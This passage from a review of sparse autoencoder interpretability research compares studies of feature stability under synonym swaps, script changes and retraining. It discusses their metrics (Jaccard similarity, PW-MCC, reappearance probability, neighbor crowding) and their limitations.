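Both findings could also be right for their own dictionaries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that the number of active features has a correct value that depends on the data. With too few, an SAE mixes features that tend to occur together, and with too many it finds other solutions that also mix features. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few. If so, adding active features would help a dictionary below its correct value and harm one above it. Reduced absorption could contribute to the improvement, since *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) infers from SAEBench results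 that absorption is worse when few features are active. Neither sensitivity study measured whether its dictionaries were above or below the correct value.

The evidence does not yet justify choosing either a small or a large k to make features reliable. Running both tests on the same TopK dictionaries, token by token and with mismatched texts as a baseline, would show whether the disagreement comes from the dictionaries or the tests.

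## Synonyms, scripts and new contexts

A paraphrase changes vocabulary, word order and length at once, so when a feature stops activating, it is hard to tell which change caused it. Other experiments change one aspect of the text, such as a single word or the script, and keep the rest as close to the original as possible.

### Replacing one word

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) made the smallest change in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, replacing one token in a prompt with a synonym. They used GPT-4.1-mini to produce 50 such versions of each prompt. The prompts were typically 5 to 30 tokens long. The researchers added "The previous sentence is about" to the end of each prompt to draw out its content, and read the SAE features at the last token. They therefore measured only the effect of the replacement on a later position, not the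 features on the replaced word itself.

They measured the overlap between two lists of features:

overlap = (number of features on both lists) / k

Each list contains the k features with the highest activations on one version of the prompt, where k is the number of features active on a separate comparison prompt. When one word was replaced with a synonym, the lists overlapped by an average of 66% to 73% in five combinations of model and dictionary. In both Gemma 2 models, the overlap was two to three percentage points lower with the wider dictionary. But none of the features selected for individual testing switched on or off.

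An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose ten features are active on a prompt, five with activations of 9.0, 7.5, 6.0, 5.0 and 4.0, and five with activations of 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. A synonym replaces the three weakest with three others in the top ten. The overlap is 7/10, but a researcher who had picked the five strongest features would see no change. The three lost features accounted for only 2.7 of the 36.5 units of total activation, or about 7%, but they count as much toward the overlap as the three strongest.

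Li and colleagues picked the five features with the highest activations on the original prompt to test whether a synonym could switch features off. Such features have large active margins, and Huang and colleagues found that features with large margins rarely drop out even under full paraphrase. To test whether a synonym could switch features on, Li and colleagues picked the five with the lowest activations, many of which may be dead. The two zeros are therefore weak evidence about a typical feature.

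If more than k features are active, a feature can leave the list and still fire, so the overlap figure doesn't show how many features stopped firing. Unrelated prompts also share features, so the baseline overlap is above zero. The study kept only pairs of unrelated prompts with an overlap below 30%, or 35% for the smaller Gemma model.

### Separating the SAE from the model

A change in the SAE's features might reflect a change in the model's own activations. To check this, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations to detect one broad property per dataset: whether a prompt was harmful, a headline was about business, a review was positive, or a text was about the arts. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on the original prompts. On altered prompts, their miss rate rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the model's representation stays largely intact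 while the SAE's changes.

The altered prompts in this check contained tokens chosen to disrupt the SAE instead of synonyms. These tokens did far more damage than synonyms and could switch off even features with clear labels. If the probes hold up under these changes, they should also hold up under synonyms.

The comparison is still uneven because a probe for harmfulness measures only one distinction in the activations, whereas the overlap responds to any change in the list of features. The activations could shift considerably in ways unrelated to harmfulness, and the SAE's features should then change too. A like-for-like test would train a second probe on the SAE's features and compare its losses with those of the first. Without that test, the results show that a broad concept survives in the model, but not that the SAE introduced the change in features.

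### The same language in another script

Many languages can appear in more than one script, so researchers can change every character of a sentence without changing its words. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, converted text in languages such as Hindi, Russian and Japanese into the Latin alphabet. They used LAPE to pick out the neurons and SAE features tied to each language, once with the native script and once with the romanized text, and compared the two sets by their Jaccard similarity:

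J = (units in both sets) / (units in at least one set)

In the ten-feature example above, J is 7/13, or 0.54, because the denominator includes the three newly active features as well as the three that stopped firing. J can therefore fall even when no feature stops firing. If ten features stay active and ten more become active, J is 0.5. This matters for unusual inputs because *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) reports that typos and other unfamiliar inputs increase the number of spurious concepts active in a model.

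For most languages, the similarity between the native and romanized sets was below 0.3, for neurons and SAE features alike. Similarity to the English sets was close to zero, so romanized Hindi did not start to look like English. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi produced a largely different set. Shuffling the words of each sentence had a much smaller effect. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity after shuffling was about 0.60, compared with about 0.25 after romanization. (Chinese, Japanese and Thai were among the most stable languages under shuffling, but they don't put spaces between words, so their scores mean little if the shuffling split sentences at spaces. Korean and Russian do use spaces and were also very stable.)

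Verma and colleagues conclude that these units mostly encode surface form. The evidence is good for the units that LAPE selects, but the size of the effect is easy to overstate. A similarity of 0.25 does not mean that three quarters of the units went silent, because the researchers selected a new set of units for each script instead of following a fixed set. An SAE feature qualified only if it fired on at least 10% of a language's tokens. A feature that fires on 11% of tokens in native Hindi and 9% in romanized Hindi would therefore be in the native set but not the romanized one, although it behaves almost the same in both.

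Another possible explanation is that the models understand romanized text poorly. To check this, the researchers had the models translate both versions into English and scored each translation by its similarity to a reference translation.

| Language | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanized | Gemma 2 9B, native | Gemma 2 9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
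| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Verma and colleagues take the scores as proof that the models know the meaning but still represent it separately in each script. This is persuasive for Russian, but the models had lost most of the meaning for Japanese, so features that track meaning should change too. The similarity between scripts also rose from about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B to about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B, which translates romanized text much better. Poor understanding probably accounts for some of the separation.

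### Serbian, which has two scripts of its own

Serbian avoids much of this problem because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the features active at the last token of 30 sentences in five Gemma 3 models. The features for the same sentence in the two scripts had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.58, compared with about 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in one script and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts.

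The effect grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, the same sentence in different scripts scored 0.50, barely above the 0.42 for unrelated sentences. In the largest, with 27 billion, the figures were 0.65 and 0.21. Corrected for chance with the formula used earlier for sensitivity, the score is 0.14 for the smallest model and 0.56 for the largest.

A larger follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), used 300 professionally translated sentences and had native speakers check the paraphrases. The figures are averages over all 62 layers of the largest model.

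| What differs between the two sentences | Example | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

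A new script therefore changed fewer features than a new wording. This seems to contradict what Verma and colleagues found, and Karne objects that romanized text is a largely synthetic form that models rarely encounter. The studies also measured different sets of features. LAPE selects units tied to one language, so it readily picks out a detector of Devanagari letters, whereas Karne counted every feature active at the last token. Both findings can be right if most of the features active on a sentence stay active when it is written in another familiar script, but the language-specific ones usually do not.

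### Labels that fail in one script

The follow-up also tested individual features. Karne chose features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features. Karne then counted how often each feature failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
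|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in three of the forms but missed it in Serbian Cyrillic.

The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to how the features were selected. Every feature had already fired on the English original, which gave English paraphrases an advantage, so Karne treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. This selection bias does not affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. At layer 53, features failed to fire on Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as on Latin text (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). At layer 16, there was no clear difference.

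Karne's tentative explanation is a difference in the amount of training text. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of pages in a large web crawl, against 6–7% for Russian, and an estimated 70% of Serbian text is in Latin letters. Cyrillic text also splits into about 14% more tokens than Latin text, but differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in feature overlap between the scripts.

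A "miss" here means that the feature did not fire at the last token, so the table probably overstates how often the features fail to fire anywhere in a sentence. The "Olympic athletes" feature, for example, might have fired earlier, on the word for "skier". It is less clear why checking only the last token would affect Cyrillic more than Latin. Karne also notes that a more general feature may have fired in place of the expected one.

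### A new kind of question

Some concepts have no fixed vocabulary at all. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied answerability, or whether the model has enough information to answer a question. They began with 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them, half answerable and half not. For each candidate feature in a dictionary of about 131,000, they fitted a simple rule that predicted answerability from the feature's score at the last token. They then applied the best rules, unchanged, to four other datasets:

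- short news passages with a question, such as where an arrest took place, when the passage may not mention the place
- passages with yes-or-no questions
- equations in which one variable may have no value
- questions about the age of a person who may be a famous actor or an invented name

On new SQuAD examples, the best features were about 80% accurate, and a linear probe on the full activations was about 90% accurate. Chance can't explain the 80%, because the best of 131,000 useless features would reach only about 55% on 2,000 balanced examples.

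The features transferred unevenly to new datasets. In layer 31, several of the top features did well on equations, and a few did well on the news passages and celebrities, but they did poorly on yes-or-no questions. The linear probe also transferred unevenly and did badly on celebrities. When the researchers began with the yes-or-no dataset instead of SQuAD, transfer was much worse. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on the original data but not on the new datasets.

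The dictionary did contain suitable features, since a separate search on each dataset always found one with over 80% accuracy. In layer 20, the features that worked well for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities differed from those the SQuAD search had found.

Heindrich and colleagues also reworded the instructions around the SQuAD questions in five ways, for example replacing "answer the question" with "respond to the inquiry". This made no noticeable difference to the features. Stability under rewording therefore did not predict whether a feature would work on a new kind of question, and a paraphrase test alone would have made these features look more general than they were.

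The datasets differ in subject, format and the reason a question can't be answered, so the experiment can't show which difference caused a failure. "Answerability" may also be a human grouping with no single counterpart in the model. A feature that correctly detects missing details in a passage would not help when the question is about an invented actor. Most of the main results also use the feature's score before the firing threshold is applied, because many features were inactive afterward. These results show whether the score carries information about answerability, not how often the feature fires.

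Changes of format can be a problem even when the task is the same. Mei and Ma also tested whether different alterations of a prompt affect the same features. When they selected features for one type of alteration and tested them on another, the features still accounted for 33% and 44% of the change in their two safety classifiers' scores. Features selected for the tested type accounted for 43% and 56%. Many of the features that respond to one type of alteration therefore respond to others, and someone building a monitor could look for them before using it.

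### When a feature ought to change

The main objection to all these tests, as to paraphrase tests, is that some features should change with the text. Whether a change is a fault depends on the meaning the researcher has claimed for the feature.

| Supposed meaning | "Doctor" becomes "physician" | Cyrillic becomes Latin | The subject changes from medicine to sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "doctor" | should stop | not applicable | should stop |
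| Medicine | should continue | should continue | should stop |
| Cyrillic text | not applicable | should stop | should continue |
| Bold text | should continue | should continue | should continue |

Features that track form can be useful. Reward models score the answers of other models, and formatting can bias those scores. *SteerRM* (2026) identified features in one reward model that fire on markdown, the symbols that mark headings, lists and bold text. Intervening on the same features in five other reward models improved their results on the hard part of the test data, by 14.2% in one case and 28.4% in another. These features should stop firing when the formatting is removed, so a test that required them to keep firing would wrongly reject them.

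For the same reason, complete overlap is not the right target for a whole set of features. If "doctor" and "physician" activated the same features, the SAE could distinguish the two words only by activation strength. Some of the 30% that changed in Li and colleagues' synonym test may be features that correctly register the choice of word. Without labels for the features that left and entered the lists, we can't tell how many of the changes are correct and how many are faults. The low similarity that Verma and colleagues found is ambiguous in the same way, since a script detector should switch off in another script.

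If people raise this objection only after seeing the results, they can excuse any miss by narrowing the label, so that "Olympic athletes" becomes "Olympic athletes, except in Serbian Cyrillic". Researchers can prevent this by fixing the meaning before the test and listing the changes in text that should not stop the feature from firing. Karne's experiment comes closest to this. The labels were already public and described content, and each feature had fired in two languages with different scripts, so neither English nor the Latin alphabet was part of the claimed meaning. This makes it hard to excuse the higher miss rate in Serbian Cyrillic by narrowing the labels. A narrower label might describe such a feature more accurately, but a person who relied on the published label to monitor Serbian text would still miss more in Cyrillic.

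## Whether the same features return when the autoencoder is retrained

The tests described so far run the same autoencoder on different text, whereas this one retrains the autoencoder on the same text from different random starting weights. If one training run produces a feature for Olympic athletes and the next doesn't, it is hard to claim that the language model contains a unit with that meaning, however reliably the feature fires. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that many researchers hope to list all the features in a model. A complete list makes sense only if the model has one correct decomposition and SAEs can find it.

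### Matching features between two dictionaries

The features of an SAE have no natural order, so feature 335 in one run is unrelated to feature 335 in another. Researchers therefore match features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Chance would not produce such a match, since in a model with 768-dimensional activations, such as GPT-2 small, the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.14. Matched features can still differ, because at a cosine of 0.7 slightly less than half of one vector's squared length (0.7², or 0.49) lies along the other.

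Features from two dictionaries can be paired in two ways. The best-match rule gives each feature its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary, even if another feature has the same counterpart. The one-to-one rule uses each counterpart only once and chooses the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds. Suppose features A1 and A2 in one dictionary both resemble B1 in the other, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.8, and both have a cosine of 0.2 with B2. The best-match rule pairs both with B1. The one-to-one rule pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, so A2 counts as missing from the other dictionary because its cosine with B2 is so low.

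The one-to-one rule is stricter than the best-match rule when one run splits a concept that another run keeps whole, but in practice the two rules mostly agree. Gerasimov and colleagues used the best-match rule, then repeated the matching one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm. The two sets of matched features had a Jaccard similarity of 0.978. The best-match rule takes much less computation.

Studies differ more in whether they also compare encoder vectors, which determine when a feature fires. Paulo and Belrose call a feature shared only if the encoder and decoder comparisons give the same counterpart and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. They call all other features orphans.

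### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of returning in each run, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight. The chance of returning must therefore vary greatly from feature to feature, which a single percentage for a pair of SAEs doesn't show.

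Orphans can be interpretable. One orphan had the description "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which predicted its firing with a score of 0.865. Its assigned counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it, and the counterpart's description was about fragments of longer words. Features found in more runs had higher interpretation scores on average, but many features found in a single run also scored well. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable features.

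Paulo and Belrose also changed the training settings one at a time. Widening the dictionary or letting more features be active at once reduced the fraction of features shared between runs, while training longer increased it. They conclude that an SAE divides up a model's activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

A very small dictionary can be much more reproducible. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into categories. They trained it with five seeds and compared all ten pairs of runs. On average, 93.3% of the features (14 out of 15) had a match, and the mean cosine similarity was 0.886.

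Fifteen features can represent only the broadest differences between sentences, which are probably easy to find from any starting point. Besides using a smaller dictionary than the one behind the 30% figure, Venhoff and colleagues used a different model, averaged the activations over each sentence and did not require the encoder vectors to match. Their result supports the stability of their own categories, but it doesn't show that shrinking an ordinary dictionary would raise its shared fraction to 93%.

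Public SAEs that share a random seed can look more reproducible than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, so similarity between two Gemma Scope dictionaries is poor evidence that independent training runs would find the same features.

### A consistency score for the whole dictionary

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with n features each,

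PW-MCC = (1/n) · max over one-to-one pairings of Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

where the sum covers the n pairs (i, j) of a pairing. The score is 1 if the dictionaries are identical apart from the order, length and sign of their vectors. With more than two runs, one averages the score over all pairs of runs.

Song and colleagues' case for testing consistency across runs is strongest for people who develop new SAE designs or publish SAEs for others to use. Reconstruction keeps improving as more features are allowed to be active, so developers can't use it to decide how many to allow. Two designs with similar reconstruction can also differ greatly in consistency. When an SAE is published, people may build labels, circuits and interventions on features that exist only in that run. Song and colleagues say two or three runs are enough for a steady estimate, and the matching took a few hours on ordinary processors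 for dictionaries of 65,536 features. They accept that a one-off study may have better uses for its computing time, but think it should then list the missing test as a limitation.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK SAEs. If an SAE perfectly reconstructs sufficiently varied data, and no two different sets of k active features can produce the same activations, then its dictionary is unique apart from the order and scale of the features. Real SAEs reconstruct imperfectly, and nobody can check whether the data are varied enough in the required sense. The theorem therefore shows that a unique dictionary is possible in principle, but it doesn't establish that a given SAE has found it.

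In tests on Pythia-160M with 16,384 features, TopK SAEs had the highest average score, 0.82. This average mostly reflected a mixture of near-copies and unrelated pairs, rather than pairs that were all fairly similar. About 83% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.58, while the rest were spread below it, some under 0.1.

Feature pairs with higher cosines were also closer in meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both features in a pair and rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.71. Each average covers only 20 pairs, but the difference is large.

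PW-MCC ignores the sign of the cosine, so it counts two features with exactly opposite directions as a perfect match, even though they fire on different inputs. This probably matters little for most features, but it could hide mismatches among the dense features that come in opposed pairs.

### The probability that a feature returns

Gerasimov and colleagues trained enough SAEs to estimate each feature's probability of reappearing. Their main experiment uses 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. One SAE serves as the anchor, and the reappearance probability r of each of its features is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match for it. A feature is stable if r is at least 0.95, which requires a match in at least 91 of the other SAEs, and unstable if r is at most 0.05, which allows a match in at most four.

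The average r was about 0.75, but few features were near the average. Many returned in almost every run, and a smaller group returned in almost none. This agrees with the pattern in Paulo and Belrose's nine Pythia SAEs, although the percentages aren't comparable because the model, layer and matching criterion differ.

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared SAE types on the same layer. One type, Hierarchical TopK, trains one dictionary to simultaneously reconstruct the activations under several limits on the number of active features.

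| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| Batch TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
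| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst for a given number of active features. In TopK SAEs, a larger k improved reconstruction but reduced stability. The trade-off Gerasimov and colleagues describe between reconstruction and stability isn't strict, since JumpReLU with 93 active features explained as much variance as TopK with 80 and had about a third as many unstable features.

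Longer training reduced the instability but did not remove it. As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell quickly at first and then levelled off at about 8%. It was 9.8% at 1 billion tokens, the amount used for the table. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, though more and more slowly.

The share of unstable features varies so much between models and layers that a result for one layer is a poor guide to another. With 16,384 features, the unstable share in GPT-2 fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10, and in Gemma 2 2B it never exceeded 4.2%. Widening the autoencoder from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

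### The disagreement over ReLU autoencoders

Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, find ReLU SAEs more stable. Song and colleagues rank the SAE types in almost the opposite order. Their ReLU SAEs had the lowest PW-MCC of seven designs on Pythia-160M, at 0.47 against 0.82 for TopK, and were again last on Gemma 2 2B, at 0.57 against 0.79.

Dead features may explain much of the conflict. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, and a dead feature usually has no close counterpart in another run. If half the features in a dictionary had perfect counterparts and the other half were dead, the dictionary would score only a little above 0.5. Song and colleagues found that many features in their ReLU SAEs fired rarely or never, and that the similarities for these features clustered near zero. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term that revives dead features. Only 0.3% of the features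 in one of their ReLU SAEs were unstable, so that SAE can't have contained many dead features pointing in random directions.

The studies also used different versions of the ReLU design and different training lengths, so dead features may not be the whole explanation. Comparing only the features that fire would show whether those of a ReLU SAE are more reproducible than those of a TopK SAE. Until then, a ranking of SAE types depends on whether the score includes dead features.

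The studies by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues used the same order of training data in every run. This isolates the effect of the starting weights, but someone who retrains an SAE from scratch would probably change the order too, and might find fewer matching features.

### What unstable features respond to

Unstable features in the GPT-2 experiment fired less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling, with typical descriptions such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and "words containing the substring 'cran' followed by a letter". Typical stable features responded to the phrase "no longer", to reflexive pronouns or to the names of languages.

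Gerasimov and colleagues counted words in the feature descriptions that predicted firing reasonably well. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. They also gave GPT-5 a hundred labelled descriptions as examples, without explaining the two labels, and asked it to label another hundred. It labelled 88% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

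The descriptions come from a language model, which might describe a spelling pattern when it can't find a meaning. But they agree with a direct measurement by Gerasimov and colleagues, who recorded which tokens each feature fired on and found that many unstable features fired on a narrow set of punctuation marks and word fragments. Some stable features also respond to a single word, so narrow firing doesn't fully separate the two groups.

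An unstable feature, such as one for words that begin with "Tor", can still be accurate. English has thousands of such fragments, and a dictionary with 16,384 features has room for only some of them, so different runs might learn features for different fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues propose another explanation, that the runs divide the same region of the activations in different ways.

### The same plane with different features

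Two SAEs could cover the same part of a model's activations without sharing any features. Suppose that part lies in a plane. One SAE covers it with three features that point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the other with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every feature in the first SAE is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the second, so the highest cosine similarity is 0.5 and no feature has a match.

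Yet either set can build any point in the plane without negative activations. For a point at 30 degrees and a distance of 1 from the centre, the first SAE uses 1.155 units of its 0-degree feature and 0.577 units of its 120-degree feature. The second uses 1.155 units at 60 degrees and 0.577 at 300. Both produce the same reconstruction with the same number of features, so training doesn't favour either set, and retraining can recover the same plane with different features.

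In a two-dimensional plane, a wheel turned by a random amount would still have spokes within 46 degrees of the old ones about three quarters of the time. In a space of several hundred dimensions, a random turn almost never brings two directions that close. This ambiguity can therefore make a feature's chance of reappearing close to zero only if the shared region has many dimensions.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. They first used a measure called effective rank to estimate how many dimensions equal numbers of stable and unstable features occupy. The unstable features occupied about 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and the stable ones about 81%. The researchers then took the main directions of the unstable features in one run and found that they accounted for nearly as much of the unstable features in other runs as in the original run.

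Some of that overlap would occur by chance, because a random subspace with 65% of the dimensions contains, on average, 65% of the squared length of any direction. But Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize unstable features from their directions in one run, and it worked almost as well in another. This makes chance a less likely explanation, because it shows that unstable features point into a recognizable part of the space even though the individual directions change.

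Their synthetic experiment, in which the true features are known, shows that the mechanism can produce this pattern. They acknowledge that it does not show that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way. If the account is right, researchers who use an unstable feature should treat the group of features around it as the unit, because the way the group is divided is arbitrary and a label on one member describes the division from a single training run.

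### Predicting stability without retraining

Most users of a published SAE can't train 95 more to test whether its features return. Activation frequency would be a convenient substitute, since stable features fire more often on average. Song and colleagues found that feature similarity between runs rose steadily with activation frequency in their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M.

| Firings per million tokens | Features | Cosine similarity with counterpart (mean ± standard deviation) |
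|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 ± 0.28 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 ± 0.30 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 ± 0.21 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 ± 0.16 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |

The averages are not much help in judging a single feature. Almost all features are in the three middle rows, where the averages differ by 0.05 to 0.10 and the spread within each row is at least two to three times that difference. Paulo and Belrose also found that the features that fired most often tended to return in every run, but many orphans fired more often than features that all the SAEs shared.

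In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues measured how well frequency and five other statistics predict stability. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70m, using three seeds. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither, and left out the rest. They also excluded features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, because a predictor could otherwise succeed just by spotting dead features. They report the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

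| Statistic from a single run | AUROC alone | AUROC of the other five without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor crowding | 0.816 | 0.837 |
| Increase in reconstruction error when the feature is removed | 0.802 | 0.867 |
| Mean activation when the feature fires | 0.780 | 0.831 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.860 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 | 0.869 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.865 |
| All six together | 0.869 | not applicable |

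Ranking features by activation frequency alone puts a stable and an unstable feature in the wrong order about 39% of the time, and removing frequency from the combined predictor does not make its predictions worse. Frequency therefore cannot replace retraining as a test of stability, at least among features that fire often enough to be tested. Activation strength predicts stability considerably better and is just as easy to measure.

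### Why crowded features return

Neighbor crowding measures how close a feature is to others in its own dictionary. It is the average cosine similarity between the feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours:

cᵢ = (1/10) · Σ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ), over the ten nearest features j

A feature whose ten nearest neighbours all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to it is more crowded than one whose nearest neighbours have a similarity of 0.2. Lim and colleagues found that crowded features were more stable. They had expected the reverse, because a crowded region seems to give an SAE more freedom to arrange its features differently. They suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run represents with many features, while isolated features may be accidents of the starting weights.

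A crowded feature might pass the 0.7 threshold more easily simply because the other dictionary has many directions nearby, any of which could count as a match. Lim and colleagues tested two versions of this explanation.

In the first test, the researchers randomly rotated the other dictionary. Rotation preserves the angles between a dictionary's directions, so the dictionary stayed just as crowded, but its directions no longer corresponded to those of the first. No feature then had a match at 0.7, so the researchers labelled as "stable" the features most similar to the rotated dictionary, in the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (AUROC 0.501), so crowding does not by itself produce matches with just any dense dictionary.

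The rotation also moves the crowded regions, so it can't rule out that a feature matches an arbitrary neighbour within the right region. The second test therefore compares when the features fire. Matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 between their activations on the same text, while the second-best match had a median of at most 0.03. The agreement was highest among the most crowded features. The matches therefore seem to be the same features rather than close neighbours.

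This is compatible with the account of reproducible subspaces. Unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones, but they still occupy several hundred, which leaves plenty of room for directions that are far apart. An unstable feature can therefore be far from its nearest neighbours and still lie in a region that every run covers.

### Where the predictor fails

Lim and colleagues trained the predictor on Pythia-70m and applied it to other models. On Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m it scored within about 0.01 of predictors trained on those models' own labels.

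On GPT-2 small, the predictor scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because of a difference in scale. The increase in reconstruction error when a feature is removed varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70m, so this statistic overwhelmed the others. After Lim and colleagues rescaled all six statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads, the score rose to 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a predictor trained on GPT-2. Rescaling doesn't require retraining the SAEs. Lim and colleagues suspect that the extreme activations at the first token of each text, which they did not remove, contribute to the difference. Crowding was still the best single statistic in GPT-2, but its AUROC was only 0.698, and frequency did no better than chance.

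The predictor also scored only 0.697 when Lim and colleagues trained it on SAEs at 50 million training tokens and applied it to the same SAEs at 1 billion. They tested only TopK SAEs, at one layer per model. At k = 256, where most features were dead, even a predictor trained on the right labels scored 0.708.

The labels are also coarse because they rest on only two other runs. A feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.75 has a 56% chance of being labeled stable and a 6% chance of being labeled unstable. More runs would make the labels more reliable, and in a check with five seeds the AUROC of crowding rose from 0.812 to 0.857. The predictor is good enough to rank an SAE's features and choose which to examine more closely, but with an AUROC of 0.87 on the clear cases, it makes too many mistakes to certify a particular feature.

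### When the two kinds of stability disagree

A feature that returns after retraining may not fire reliably on reworded text, and some choices that improve one kind of stability appear to harm the other. For example, longer training makes features more likely to return. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could clearly classify, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion. But in the GPT-2 experiments of Huang and colleagues, rare features became less sensitive as training grew from 200,000 to 10 million tokens. The two studies' training ranges don't overlap, so sensitivity might recover later, but measuring only one kind of stability would give a misleading picture of what training does.

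Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found that TopK features are less likely to reappear after retraining when k, the number of features active at once, is larger. Tian and colleagues found that features in dictionaries with more active features were more sensitive, meaning more likely to activate on reworded text, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite. If Tian and colleagues' finding holds for a given dictionary, a larger k would make its features more sensitive but less likely to reappear.

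Stability and sensitivity also differ in how they relate to crowding. Crowding was the best predictor of whether a feature returns, but Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation between a feature's sensitivity and its similarity to its nearest neighbour. They used a different model and counted one neighbour instead of ten, so the comparison is rough.

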